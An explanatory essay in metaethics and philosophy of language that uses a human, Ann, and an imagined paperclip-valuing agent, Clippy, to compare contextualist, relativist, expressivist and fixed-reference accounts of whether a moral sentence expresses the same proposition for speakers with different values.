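# Does a moral sentence express the same proposition when the speaker has different values?

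## The question and the worked case

Metaethics studies what moral claims mean, what (if anything) makes them true and how anyone could know them. One of its long-standing questions, which is as much about language as about ethics, is whether two speakers with different values say the same thing when they utter the same moral sentence. If they do, people with very different values can agree and disagree about right and wrong in much the way astronomers agree and disagree about Mars. If they don't, some moral arguments have no common subject, and the shared vocabulary makes this hard to see.

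Real moral disputes make poor test cases because they often have sources other than a difference in values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) cites the death penalty, where people who disagree often hold different beliefs about its effects. It also lists self-interest, prejudice and lack of reflection as sources of moral conflict. Philosophers still argue about how much disagreement would remain without these factors, but in a thought experiment they can stipulate that some does.

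The worked case has two speakers, Ann and Clippy. Ann has ordinary human values, such as caring about fairness and about people's lives and happiness. Clippy is an imaginary agent that values only the number of paperclips in the world, and it would still value only that after learning every relevant fact and reflecting for any length of time. Telling Clippy about human suffering will not change its mind, since it already knows all about it.

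Ann and Clippy, speaking the same language, both utter the sentence "One shouldn't convert humans into paperclips." Have they agreed about something?

On another occasion Ann utters the sentence again and Clippy replies, "One should convert humans into paperclips." They sound as if they disagree, but that impression is evidence of disagreement only if Clippy's reply bears on what Ann said, which is the point in question. The first exchange raises a question about agreement and this one a question about disagreement, and the two questions may need different answers.

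### What it takes to say the same thing

"Saying the same thing" is ambiguous, and philosophers of language have separate words for its different senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* gives an example in which Greg and Molly each say "I am hungry". They have used the same sentence, which is a string of words that anyone can use again, but they have produced two utterances, which are events at particular times and places.

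The third thing to count is the proposition, which is what a speaker says is the case. A proposition is true or false, and different people can believe it and put it into different words. Greg said that Greg is hungry and Molly said that Molly is, so they expressed different propositions. Cohen (2008), in *Kaplan on Demonstratives*, gives an example of two people expressing the same proposition in mostly different words. Bill remarks on Monday, "I am hungry today", and Hillary tells him on Tuesday, "You were hungry yesterday."

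The truth-conditions of an utterance are the way things must be for it to be true. Silk (2013), in *Truth Conditions and the Meanings of Ethical Terms*, explains them through a competent speaker's ability to tell whether a sentence is true in a given situation. For example, someone who understands "The diamond is inside the box" can do this by looking at a picture of the situation. Dividing possible situations into those where the sentence is true and those where it isn't gives its truth-conditions.

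Propositions and truth-conditions are closely related but may not be identical. Silk compares the claim that torturing babies for fun is wrong with the theorem that four colours are enough for any flat map. Suppose that both are true and could not have been false. Then both are true in every possible situation, so they have the same truth-conditions if we identify truth-conditions with the situations in which a claim is true, although one is about cruelty and the other about maps. Philosophers disagree about how to handle this puzzle, but they generally accept that a proposition fixes its truth-conditions. So if Ann's utterance and Clippy's differ in truth-conditions, the two have expressed different propositions. A match in truth-conditions would not settle whether the propositions are the same.

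How can one sentence carry different propositions? The standard account comes from the philosopher David Kaplan. Kaplan (1989), in *Demonstratives*, distinguishes two kinds of meaning. The content of a sentence in a context is what the speaker says there, in other words the proposition. The character is the rule, set by the conventions of the language, that fixes the content in each context. It is also what a competent speaker knows. Both can be written as functions:

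- character: contexts → contents
- content: possible circumstances → truth or falsity

The character of "I am hungry" takes a context, with its speaker and time, and returns the proposition that this speaker is hungry at that time. Greg and Molly therefore express different propositions when they each say it, even though the character is the same. Kaplan notes that if what two speakers say differs in truth-value, they have said different things. But they can also say different things when both speak truly, because what one said could have been true while what the other said was false. This is the case if Greg and Molly are both hungry at noon and each says so.

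"Bank" works differently. One person says "I'm going to the bank" and means the riverside, while another means the place with the cash machines. No single rule determines the right meaning from the context, as one does for "I". English has two words that sound alike, and a learner has to pick up each separately.

Some sentences express the same proposition no matter who says them or when. Kaplan's example is "All persons alive in 1977 will have died by 2077".

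Moral "should" could in principle resemble any of these. If it is like "I", Ann and Clippy follow the same rule in using it but say different things with it. Anyone who defends that idea must answer the objection that it makes people who plainly disagree merely talk about different things. If it is like "bank", Ann and Clippy do not share even a rule. If it is like Kaplan's sentence about 1977, they say the same thing, and one of them may be badly wrong.

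### What Clippy might be doing with "should"

We need to know what Clippy is doing when it utters a moral sentence before we can ask which proposition it expresses. Clippy could be doing at least three different things with the same words.

Clippy could be reporting what humans call right. A visitor at a royal court may tell a friend "One shouldn't sit down before the king does" while finding the rule absurd. Similarly, Clippy may utter the test sentence and mean, roughly, that human morality forbids turning people into paperclips. That is true, Ann can accept it, and Clippy can believe it without changing its values or behavior. But it is probably not what Ann meant. She was talking about conversion, not human opinion, and she would not take her sentence back if she learned that most humans had come to accept conversion.

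Or Clippy could be merely making the sound. Perhaps it has found that humans calm down when they hear those words, and plays them through a loudspeaker as one might whistle to a horse. Then Clippy has put forward no proposition of its own, and there is nothing for Ann to agree with. (Lying is another matter. A liar uses words with their meanings and puts forward something he doesn't believe, so if Clippy is lying we still have to ask what the lie is.)

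The remaining possibility is that Clippy uses "should" to settle its own choices. It weighs its options, decides what it "should" do, and does it. If it learns that a plan will yield fewer paperclips than it thought, it withdraws the "should". When another paperclip enthusiast hesitates, Clippy uses the same word to urge it on.

This deciding use is the hard case. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell 2013) retells a very similar example from R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals*. A missionary lands on an island inhabited by cannibals. The cannibals use "good" as he does, as a general term of praise for people and their actions, but they apply it to different people and actions. A word's practical role is what it does in settling what to do or in commending things. The missionary and the cannibals give "good" the same practical role but apply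 it to different things, as Ann and Clippy do with "should". We usually say that two people share a word when they give it the same practical role and apply it to the same things. Here only the practical role is the same, and it is far from obvious which of the two counts for more.

Clippy may know what "wrong" means even though it applies the word dreadfully. Silk argues that the meanings of moral terms do not presuppose any particular view on how to live. A critic of utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if it produces the most happiness overall, can know what "wrong" means while rejecting utilitarians' view of which acts are wrong. But two human moralists agree about a great many cases, whereas Ann and Clippy may agree about hardly any except by accident, so it is unclear how far the comparison applies to Clippy.

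### Three outcomes, two rankings

A small model makes the conflict definite. Suppose there are three ways things can turn out, and both speakers know exactly what each involves.

| Outcome | Humans | Paperclips | Ann's ranking | Clippy's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all live | 10 | first | third |
| B | half become paperclips | 1,000 | second | second |
| C | all become paperclips | 1,000,000 | third | first |

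Only the order of the figures matters. Ann ranks A over B over C, and Clippy ranks C over B over A. A ranking of outcomes like this is one form that a standard can take. (A set of norms for judging actions is another.)

The test sentence, "One shouldn't convert humans into paperclips", holds by a ranking when the ranking's top outcome contains no conversion. If the top outcome does contain conversion, the opposite sentence, "One should convert humans into paperclips", holds instead. Ann's top outcome is A, which contains no conversion, so the test sentence holds by her ranking. Clippy's top outcome is C, which contains conversion, so the opposite sentence holds by its ranking.

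The rule is a simplified version of the semantics that Angelika Kratzer developed for "must", "ought" and similar words. Suikkanen's *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism* explains that the context first supplies a set of possible worlds that correspond to the options open to people. A moral standard then ranks those worlds from best to worst. "We must not eat meat" is true if nobody eats meat in any of the top-ranked worlds. Suikkanen mentions a debate over how this semantics should handle "ought", which seems weaker than "must". The model treats "should" as if it were as strong as "must". It also leaves out uncertainty, which raises some well-known problems for Kratzer's semantics.

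"Holds by a ranking" and "is true" mean different things. Everyone in the debate can accept that outcome A ranks first for Ann and last for Clippy, since these are facts about what the two agents prefer. They disagree about whether and how such facts affect the truth of the test sentence when Ann or Clippy says it.

Suppose living humans run the wire factories, so outcome A contains two million paperclips instead of ten. Clippy now ranks A first, C second and B third. Its top outcome contains no conversion, so it can sincerely utter the test sentence as its own verdict on what to do. Ann says the sentence too, and it holds by both rankings.

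But if the factories close, Clippy will give up its "shouldn't" judgment and Ann will keep hers. This doesn't yet show that they said different things, though they may have, because two people can believe one proposition on different grounds. Suppose a man thinks a bridge is unsafe because he has seen the rust, and his sister thinks so because an engineer told her. Learning that the engineer was drunk would shake her belief but not his, though both believed the same thing about the bridge. Clippy's paperclip count might be part of the truth-conditions of its utterance, in which case the propositions differ. Or it might only be Clippy's reason for accepting a proposition that Ann accepts for better reasons. Much of the argument between the rival theories is about which description is correct.

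"One should not convert humans" is a stronger claim than "It is not the case that one should convert humans," and confusing the two would make the exchange in which Clippy answers back harder to follow. The two sentences have the same truth value on Ann's ranking, and also on Clippy's, because each ranking has a single top outcome, which either contains conversion or doesn't. They can differ for an agent that values only staples. If outcomes A, B and C contain the same number of staples, they tie for first place on this agent's ranking. The natural extension of the rule to ties, which also matches Kratzer's rule, is that "One should convert" holds only if every top outcome contains conversion, and "One shouldn't convert" only if none does. Neither holds on the staple agent's ranking, so "It is not the case that one should convert humans" is true there even though "One should not convert humans"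 is not.

If O(c) stands for "one should convert", then O(not-c) and not-O(c) are different claims. They are easy to confuse in English because "I don't think you should go" nearly always means that you should stay.

Clippy's reply therefore goes further than a bare denial of Ann's sentence, because it claims that converting humans into paperclips is the thing to do. The staple agent could accept the bare denial, "It is not the case that one shouldn't convert humans into paperclips", with indifference.

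### Five answers

If we restore the original figures and Clippy uses "should" to settle its choices, there are five main accounts of what the two speakers have said. The speakers express different propositions on two of these accounts and the same proposition on two others, while the fifth starts from neither claim.

Contextualists hold that a moral sentence has one linguistic meaning but expresses different propositions in different contexts, because the context (usually the speaker) supplies the standard. Ann and Clippy therefore express different propositions. On the fixed-reference view, each community's moral word names one fixed property, even when its members describe situations where they would have had different values. Ann's word and Clippy's name different properties, so they express different propositions on this view too.

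Defenders of the shared-proposition view reply that everyone who uses a genuine moral "should" expresses the same proposition with the test sentence, whatever they value. Truth relativists also hold that Ann and Clippy express the same proposition, but they think its truth depends on the standard of whoever assesses it, so it is true by Ann's standard and false by Clippy's. Expressivists explain the sentence's meaning by the attitude or plan it expresses rather than by a fact it describes. On their view, Ann and Clippy say the same thing when they voice the same plan, and any shared proposition has to be explained in terms of such attitudes or plans.

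## The speaker's standard is part of what is said

Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, uses judgments of height to explain how moral judgments could be relative. George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and without some comparison it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall. Similarly, an act would be right or wrong only in relation to a set of moral demands. Speakers usually leave these demands unmentioned, but they can state them, as when a woman tells her brother that he, as a Christian, ought to turn the other cheek, and adds that she would hit back.

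Contextualists apply this idea to moral sentences. They hold that the test sentence, like "George is tall", is incomplete until the context supplies a standard.

### Kratzer's rule for "should"

Kratzer's semantics, which the worked case used in a simplified form, makes the idea precise. Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, describe it as orthodox in linguistics. If R is the set of relevant possibilities that the context supplies, S is the standard it supplies, and Best(R, S) contains the members of R that no other member beats by S, the rule is:

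- "should p" is true, given R and S, if and only if p holds in every member of Best(R, S).

For Ann and Clippy, R contains the outcomes A, B and C. On the simplest version of contextualism, S is the speaker's own ranking.

| Speaker and sentence | Best outcome by the speaker's standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: "One shouldn't convert humans" | A, no conversion | true |
| Clippy: "One shouldn't convert humans" | C, conversion | false |
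| Clippy: "One should convert humans" | C, conversion | true |

With these figures, Clippy would sincerely say the test sentence only by mistake, perhaps after miscounting. Ann has claimed, roughly, that the outcome best for people's lives and happiness involves no conversion, while Clippy has claimed that the outcome with the most paperclips involves no conversion. Ann's claim is true and Clippy's is false, but they don't conflict, because they are about different things.

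Clippy then counts again and says, "One should convert humans into paperclips." This statement is true, and so was Ann's. Ann can accept the proposition Clippy expresses, since she also knows which outcome contains the most paperclips. Contextualists usually locate the opposition between them in what each wants done, rather than in the propositions they express.

On Harman's view in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Ann can grant that Clippy's sentence is true when Clippy says it, yet refuse to say it herself or conclude that one should convert humans. Harman discusses a similar problem about two people who disagree over eating meat. We can normally infer "Snow is white" from "'Snow is white' is true", and vice versa. But if Jack says "I am sick" and speaks truly, it doesn't follow that I am sick. Harman thinks this kind of inference fails for relative claims in general.

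The set of possibilities matters as much as the standard. Björnsson and Finlay quote a dialogue by the philosopher Frank Jackson about Lucretia, a poisoner. One speaker says she ought to have used less painful poisons. The other replies that she ought to have used painless ones, and the first then says she ought to have used political means instead. Each reply seems fair because it brings in a better alternative. Similarly, if some disaster made outcome A impossible, Ann's best remaining outcome would be B, and by Kratzer's rule "One should convert humans" would be true when she said it, even though her values had not changed.

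The rule can give the wrong answer when people lack information. Suikkanen presents a well-known example from Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, but we don't know which, and water is rising. We have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If we block the right one, all ten survive. If we block the wrong one, all ten drown. If we block neither, one dies. When the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five lives on average (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) and blocking neither saves nine, so most people think that we should block neither. But the best possibilities are those in which everyone survives, and in all of those we have blocked a shaft. The rule therefore implies that we should block one.

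Contextualists can repair it by letting the standard rank actions by their expected value, given the available information. Björnsson and Finlay accordingly treat "ought" as relative to both a body of information and a standard. In the case of Ann and Clippy, the information is the same and only the standards differ.

### Whose standard counts

The simplest answer, which James Dreier gave in 1990 under the name "speaker relativism", is that the proposition a moral sentence expresses depends on the speaker's standard. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, restates the view in Kaplan's terms. The character of "wrong" is a rule that takes the speaker's moral outlook and returns a property of actions. Ann and Clippy follow the same rule, but it returns a different property for each of them.

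Other contextualists, such as David Wong and David Copp, take the standard to be the moral code of the speaker's community. The proposition Clippy expresses then depends on whether it has a community of its own. If it belongs to a society of paperclip enthusiasts, "One should convert humans" is true when Clippy says it. If it lives alone among humans and we count theirs as its community, the sentence is false, even though Clippy uses it to decide what to do.

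People belong to several communities at once, which causes a similar problem. Suikkanen's *Contextualism, Moral Disagreement, and Proposition Clouds* discusses a real case from Russ Shafer-Landau. A young woman in France escaped her family's attempt to force her to undergo a clitoridectomy, and won a lawsuit against them. She belonged both to French society and to an Algerian immigrant community. Suppose she had said, "What they are doing to me is wrong." This is true by the French code, but might not be by the immigrant community's code. It seems absurd that a rule of language picking the larger or the smaller community should decide whether her family wronged her.

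According to Harman, a relativist who makes a moral judgment without naming a morality is speaking in relation to one she accepts, and she presupposes that her audience and the people she is judging accept it too. He considers it a misuse of language to judge people by a morality they don't accept.

Harman holds that a moral demand applies to someone only if he accepts it, or fails to accept it only because of ignorance, a failure to reason something through, or some nonmoral mental defect such as irrationality. Clippy knows all the facts, has reflected on them and has no such defect, but it still doesn't accept the demand not to convert people into paperclips. So Ann can tell other humans that they shouldn't convert people, but on Harman's view she can't properly say this of Clippy.

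Many people will find that hard to accept, and Harman's students were divided over a similar case. He asked them to imagine invulnerable Martians who do not care about human beings and have no reason to refrain from harming us, and then asked whether it would be wrong of the Martians to harm us. Some students said no. Others said yes but withdrew it when he reminded them that the Martians had no reason to hold back. Others insisted that the Martians must have a moral reason, despite his stipulation. Harman reports these responses from class discussions and gives no numbers, so we can't tell which is most common.

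The most flexible contextualists allow the relevant standard to be any that is salient in the conversation. Björnsson and Finlay give the example of someone retelling *Huckleberry Finn*, who might say that Huck knew he ought to turn in Jim, the runaway slave, but was too humane to do it. The speaker is using the standards of Huck's society, and nobody would think she endorses them. When people make their own moral claims, as Ann does, they normally use the standards they accept.

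### Finlay's ends

Stephen Finlay goes further and argues, in *‘Ought’: Out of Order*, that Kratzer's ranking was a mistake, at least for normative words. In his end-relational theory, the context supplies an end, and "ought" is about probability. He sets out the theory in *Oughts and Ends*, starting from predictions such as "It ought to rain tomorrow", which means roughly that rain is more likely than the alternatives. Similarly, "In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd" means roughly that, if we suppose Max evades arrest, he is more likely to mingle with the crowd than to do any of the alternatives.

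We can work backwards from success to find the action most likely to succeed. Suppose Max would escape 60 per cent of the time by mingling and 30 per cent of the time by slipping out of the back door. We ignore his own preferences and treat him as equally likely to try either. If we then learn only that he escaped, the probability that he mingled is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or two thirds.

Finlay treats moral uses as instrumental uses whose end the speaker leaves unstated for rhetorical effect. Ann's end might be that everyone lives, which happens only in outcome A of the model, where there is no conversion. Clippy's end is the largest possible number of paperclips, which occurs only in C. This gives the same verdicts as Kratzer's rule.

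Even if "ought" only describes how likely things are, it can still sound like advice. The review *Confusion of Tongues* (2015), of Finlay's book of the same name, gives an example of how a description can do this. Someone is kicking a photocopier and a bystander says, "To make it scan, you have to log in first." Her words describe how the machine works, but by saying them she recommends logging in.

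Evers raises a problem for Finlay's end-relational theory in *The End-Relational Theory of ‘Ought’ and the Weight of Reasons*. If you ought to do something, it seems to follow that the balance of reasons favours doing it, and vice versa. Evers works out what the weight of a reason would have to be if it, like "ought", were a matter of probability, and finds that these inferences remain unexplained. The objection affects Finlay's analysis, but a contextualist who keeps Kratzer's ranking can ignore it.

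### Ann is not talking about herself

Contextualism is easily confused with a cruder theory on which "Conversion is wrong" means "I disapprove of conversion". On the cruder theory, Ann would be describing her own attitude, and if she stopped disapproving of conversion, it would no longer be wrong in her sense of the word.

On Dreier's view, a speaker's attitudes help determine what she is talking about when she makes a moral claim, but she isn't talking about those attitudes. He compares moral words to "yesterday". If I say that it rained yesterday, the day I speak determines which date I mean, but I have stated a fact about the weather on that date, and I could have stated it by giving the date. Dreier imagines a committed utilitarian, Alastair, who says that it is sometimes permissible to imprison an innocent person. Alastair is saying that this is sometimes among the options that produce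 the most happiness, and he isn't saying anything about himself or his approval.

Björnsson and Finlay put the standard inside the proposition. On their account, Ann says that one ought-relative-to-S not to convert humans, where S is her standard. Dreier instead uses the standard to select a property, which the proposition attributes to actions. The two propositions differ in content, but neither includes the claim that Ann accepts S.

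Ann can therefore say, "Even if I came to value only paperclips, one shouldn't convert humans", and be right, because she judges the imagined situation by the standard she has now. As Suikkanen explains, a contextualist can let the speaker's actual attitudes fix what her words refer to even when she talks about situations in which her attitudes are different. If Ann really did come to value only paperclips, she would express a different proposition with "One should convert humans" than she would now, and the proposition she expressed earlier with "one shouldn't convert humans" would still be true.

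Contextualism also allows Ann and Clippy to be wrong about what their own standards imply, for instance because they do not know the relevant facts. If humans ran the wire factories and Clippy did not know this, it would say "One should convert humans" and speak falsely by its own standard.

A standard can also be hard to apply. Björnsson and Finlay point out that moral standards might be highly abstract, as they would be if Kantians or utilitarians were right about the principles of morality. Alastair could know everything about a proposed law and still add up its effects on happiness incorrectly. Dreier adds that the relevant disapproval may be what the speaker would feel under ideal conditions, in which case Ann could also be wrong about her idealised values. Because such mistakes are possible, humans with similar values can argue about a common subject and correct each other. This doesn't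 give Clippy and Ann a common subject, since Clippy would still value only paperclips after full reflection.

### The case for the view

"You should use a thinner needle" is good advice for someone mending silk but bad advice for someone repairing a sail. The speaker doesn't have to add "if you don't want to tear the cloth", because the purpose is obvious. People also talk about what one should do according to the rules of war or etiquette. *Metaethical Contextualism and the Problem of Disagreement* (Loveall, 2018) gives the example "Sophia should use her rightmost fork when eating her salad", which is true if American etiquette requires it.

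The standard can even change in the middle of a conversation. Björnsson and Finlay imagine someone saying that a killer ought to have used a silencer. A second person answers that he ought not to have killed at all, and the first agrees. The first speaker was judging by the killer's goals, and the second replaced them with a moral standard. Jackson's explanation of the Lucretia dialogue, that new alternatives have come up, would also work here, but it doesn't cover every such case. If the only alternatives are that the killer succeeds or fails, success ranks higher by his goals and failure may rank higher by a moral standard, so the ranking can change without any new alternatives.

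Kratzer's rule handles all of these uses with one meaning for "should". Björnsson and Finlay argue that anyone who denies that moral "should" is relative to a standard must give it a different logical form from "should" in talk of needles and forks. It would be a strange coincidence if the same word had both forms, so it is reasonable to prefer a theory that avoids this.

But this argument supports less than contextualists want. Someone who thinks that Ann and Clippy express the same proposition can accept Kratzer's rule and add that, when "should" is moral, the ranking is always by the one true morality. The needle example shows that the standard for "should" can vary with the kind of talk, but not that it varies between speakers within moral talk.

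Dreier's main argument supplies the missing step. We expect people's moral judgments to motivate them. If someone says one shouldn't eat meat and then orders a steak without reluctance, we wonder whether he meant it. Dreier thinks this connection between judgment and motivation is part of what it is to make a moral judgment, so a theory of moral language should explain it. It is easy to explain if each speaker's moral words get their content from that speaker's motivating attitudes. This view also fits Clippy, whose use of "should" follows its plans.

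The cruder theory's explanation of moral motivation fails when a judgment is false, although it seems equally good at first. If "Conversion is wrong" reported Ann's disapproval and she was mistaken about her own feelings, she would lack both the disapproval and the motivation. But false moral beliefs motivate people as strongly as true ones. Dreier's solution, as Suikkanen presents it, is that we can think of one property in two ways. Alastair can think of an act as producing the most happiness or as right. When he thinks of it as right, his own motivating attitudes determine which property he means, so he is inclined to do the act even if he has miscalculated its effects.

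Contextualism also doesn't require special moral facts. Once the speaker's outlook has determined which proposition a moral sentence expresses, ordinary facts about happiness or paperclips make it true. Expressivists can do without special moral facts too, and they also have an explanation of motivation. But contextualists can explain the meanings of longer sentences, such as "If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong", in the usual way, because the parts have ordinary truth-conditions. Expressivists have to build those meanings up from attitudes.

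### Motion, mass and what speakers mean

Ann would probably object that she is saying one shouldn't convert humans, full stop, and not just relative to her standard. Loveall makes a similar objection using the example of Jessica, who believes that God's commands determine right and wrong and says that abortion is always wrong. On the usual contextualist account, she has said that abortion is wrong according to this theory, which could be true even if God did not exist. Jessica surely meant more than that.

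Harman replies with an analogy to motion, which is never absolute. A passenger asleep on a train is still relative to the carriage and moving relative to the station. But people who had never thought about frames of reference made plenty of good judgments about motion. A farmer who said "The cart is moving" was responding to its motion relative to the ground, whether he realised it or not, and it would be silly to call his remark false just because he believed in absolute motion. Harman thinks people who make moral judgments are similarly responding to what is right and wrong relative to some moral framework, and that it makes sense to count their judgments as true when they get this right.

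This explains how Ann could be reliable about something whose nature she misunderstands, but not how her standard became part of what she said. In the dispute over Copernicus, people who said that the Earth stands still meant that it didn't move at all, which Copernicus's supporters denied. The people who said it were not making the trivial claim that the Earth stands still relative to its own surface. We may find some relative claim that a speaker was right about without supposing that she expressed it.

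Harman claims less about language than the comparison might suggest. He presents moral relativism as primarily a thesis about how the world is. In 1978 he limited the thesis about meaning to relativists' own usage. Someone who stops believing in absolute right and wrong can keep the words by changing how she uses them, as Einstein did with "mass". Harman later grants that we could define two predicates for the judgments of people who believe in absolute morality. One would never apply to these judgments, and the other would apply whenever they were correct relative to the speaker's framework. This leaves the question of which of the two is the predicate "true". Stephen Stich complains in *What Is Harman Style Relativism* that Harman needs a semantic theory to answer this question and has not provided one.

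Loveall's own solution is that what speakers say depends partly on their beliefs about their standards. If Jessica and her opponent both think that there is an objectively correct morality, her claim is true only if her standard really is correct and forbids abortion. This captures what she meant, but it creates a serious problem for contextualists who think that no standard is objectively correct, because they would have to say that her claim is false. They would have to say the same about Ann's claim if Ann and the person she is arguing with are also convinced that morality is objective.

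The comparison with physics also fails for disagreement. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lessons from Einstein on Ethics* (2005) considers a woman on a train who says she is sitting still while someone outside says she is moving fast. They don't take themselves to disagree, and nobody would do research to find out which of them is right. Once people know they are using different frames, they have nothing left to argue about. Ann and Clippy know everything about each other's standards, and Harman holds that relativists in their position must either stop making the unqualified claim or misuse the language. But Ann seems to have every reason to keep telling Clippy that one shouldn't convert humans into paperclips.

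## Different communities, different subjects

On the fixed-reference view, Ann is right to keep saying that one shouldn't convert humans into paperclips. Clippy could even agree with her once it understood what she meant by "should", but it would still go on converting humans.

Ann's community and Clippy's use words that sound the same, but Ann's word refers to something to do with human lives and happiness, and Clippy's to something to do with paperclips. The philosopher Richard Boyd came to a view of this kind in the 1980s by comparing moral words with scientific ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, came to another in blog posts from 2008 to 2012 and defended it at length against his readers.

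### Water and goodness

People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H2O. They recognised it by its look and taste, and by finding it in rivers and lakes. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that words like "water" name whatever stuff people were dealing with when they used them, so "water" named H2O all along. Putnam imagined a planet whose inhabitants use the word "water" for the liquid in their rivers and lakes, which looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, which he called XYZ. If a visitor from Earth says "Water is H2O" and a local answers "Water is not H2O", both speak truly and they don't disagree, because each is talking about the liquid on their own planet.

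Boyd applied this idea to "good" in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). On his theory, a word names a property when causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. For example, people drink water, boil it and wash in it, and they correct one another when something that looks like water turns out to be gin, so H2O regulates their use of "water" even if they know no chemistry.

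Boyd thought that a cluster of human goods regulates our use of "good" in much the same way. These goods satisfy important human needs, and include friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life and the enjoyment of art. They belong together because, in favourable conditions, having some makes it easier to have the others. An action is good to the extent that it promotes the cluster, and people find out which actions do so partly by trying different ways of living together. They can be badly wrong about this for centuries, as people were when they thought water was an element.

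Boyd's theory is about "good", but we can extend it to "should" in the worked case by supposing that one should do whatever is best. Human goods then regulate Ann's use of "should", and the number of paperclips regulates Clippy's, since Clippy corrects its use of the word against the paperclip count.

This only works if Clippy has a usage of its own. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still named elms, because he relied on people who could. If Clippy learned "should" from humans and means by it whatever they mean, then its word names the human property, and "One should convert humans into paperclips" is false when Clippy says it. Clippy's word names the paperclip property only if Clippy no longer defers to human usage. A whole society of paperclip enthusiasts would be a clearer example than one Clippy living among humans. But Terence Horgan and Mark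 Timmons's well-known Moral Twin Earth objection rests on the intuition that even two societies with different usages could disagree with each other about what is good.

### A function nobody can write down

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky starts from how a mind labels its options, using the example of a simple machine for saving children's lives. The machine works forwards from its possible actions, marking every situation it could reach, and backwards from situations in which the child lives, marking every situation that leads to one of them. If a switch stops a train that would hit the child, and a string flips the switch, the backward marks spread from the child's survival to the switch and then to the string. The machine has a plan when the two sets of marks meet. The backward mark could have any name inside the program, but it stands for leading to the child's survival.

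Yudkowsky thinks the human "should" is a mark of this kind but stands for something much bigger. It covers whether people survive, are happy and control their own lives, among many other things. It also covers the moral arguments that would change a person's mind if she heard them, so her current values only approximate it. People use this standard constantly, but nobody could write it down.

A judgment can be true or false even if nobody can state the standard behind it. Yudkowsky imagines our brains automatically showing us the remainder when the number of objects in a group is divided by five. A group of 17 would then look like a group of 2 in this respect, even to someone who couldn't count. Someone who said the two groups shared this look would be right, even though the look wouldn't be an extra physical ingredient of the objects, like an electric charge. Yudkowsky thinks rightness is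 similar, in that a question about what is right has a correct answer even though rightness isn't an extra ingredient of actions.

He develops the point in a fable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008). The Pebblesorters care only about making correct heaps of pebbles, but they can't say what makes a heap correct. A leader once declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more like it. Later generations came to feel that 91 was wrong and scattered the heaps. Two countries fought a war over heaps of 1,957 until a philosopher placed a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19.

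The reader can work out that a heap is correct when its number is prime, though the Pebblesorters never do. Since 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103, the leader was wrong, and so were the people who fought for heaps of 1,957. They were wrong by their own standard, although none of them had ever stated it. Sceptics in the fable conclude from the quarrelling that no heap is really correct or incorrect, and they are wrong too.

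In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky invents the word "clippyflurph" for what Clippy looks for where a human would look for a justification. Humans are right that there is no justification for filling the universe with paperclips, and Clippy is right that there is no clippyflurph for preserving life, so the two findings don't conflict. Yudkowsky adds that Clippy's choice of paperclips really is arbitrary, since an arbitrary choice is one without a justification, but this doesn't trouble Clippy because it wasn't looking for justifications.

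In the worked case, let R be the function that Ann's "should" stands for, and let P be the function that counts paperclips. R ranks outcome A highest and P ranks outcome C highest, so Ann's test sentence and Clippy's "One should convert humans into paperclips" are both true. A careful translator would not translate Clippy's word as "should". She would tell Ann that, according to Clippy, converting humans produces the most paperclips, which Ann already believes.

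Clippy can accept what Ann said too. Yudkowsky thinks Clippy would not normally work out what is right, because the answer doesn't help it make paperclips. But if Clippy learned what Ann's word stood for, it could apply R to the three outcomes and get her answer. In the comments on *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, Yudkowsky describes a similar meeting between humans and aliens who eat babies. With a correct translation, both sides would agree about what is moral and what counts as "babyeating", and they would know that they cared about different things.

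### If humans came to love paperclips

A rigid designator is an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe. "Mount Everest" is one, but "the highest mountain on Earth" is not. If we describe a situation in which Everest is a kilometre lower, "Mount Everest" still picks out Everest, but "the highest mountain on Earth" picks out K2.

"What humans value", like "the highest mountain on Earth", refers to whatever fits the description. If someone put a drug in the water supply that made every human love paperclips above everything else, what humans value would be paperclips. If "right" meant "whatever humans value", it would be right in that situation to convert people into paperclips. Most of us would say that it would still be wrong and that the drug had done something terrible to us. A theory on which right is whatever one's species wants therefore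 fails the counterfactual test.

Yudkowsky applies the test to himself. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, it would not become right for him to kill them. He explains this by distinguishing two kinds of function:

- two-place: right(person, action)
- one-place: right(action)

To evaluate the two-place function, we have to know what the person values, and the pill changes that. The one-place function takes only the action and its effects, such as whether anyone died. Yudkowsky says that his word "right" stands for a one-place function. When he imagines himself after the pill, he applies that function to what he would do then, without considering the values he would then have.

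The test also separates moral judgments from personal preferences. Yudkowsky uses it this way in the comments on his *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good* (2008), where a reader had asked about choosing ice cream. Suppose you choose rocky road over almond praline because you like walnuts better than almonds. If you came to like almonds better, it would be right for you to choose praline, so your reason included a fact about your own tastes. But if you drag a child off a railway track, your reason is that she would otherwise die, and it would be just as good a reason if you had stopped caring about children. You need a brain to make either judgment, but that doesn't make the moral judgment about your brain, just as 2 + 3 isn't about transistors when a calculator uses them to add.

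The philosopher Toby Ord suggested summarizing the theory as the claim that "I should do X" means that I would attempt to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) by comparing two calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3", the first calculator works out what 2 + 3 is, while the second works out what it will itself display when someone presses "2 + 3". The first can malfunction and give a wrong answer, but whatever the second displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks we are like the first calculator. If "right" meant "what I would decide to do", we would be like the second, and anything we decided would be right.

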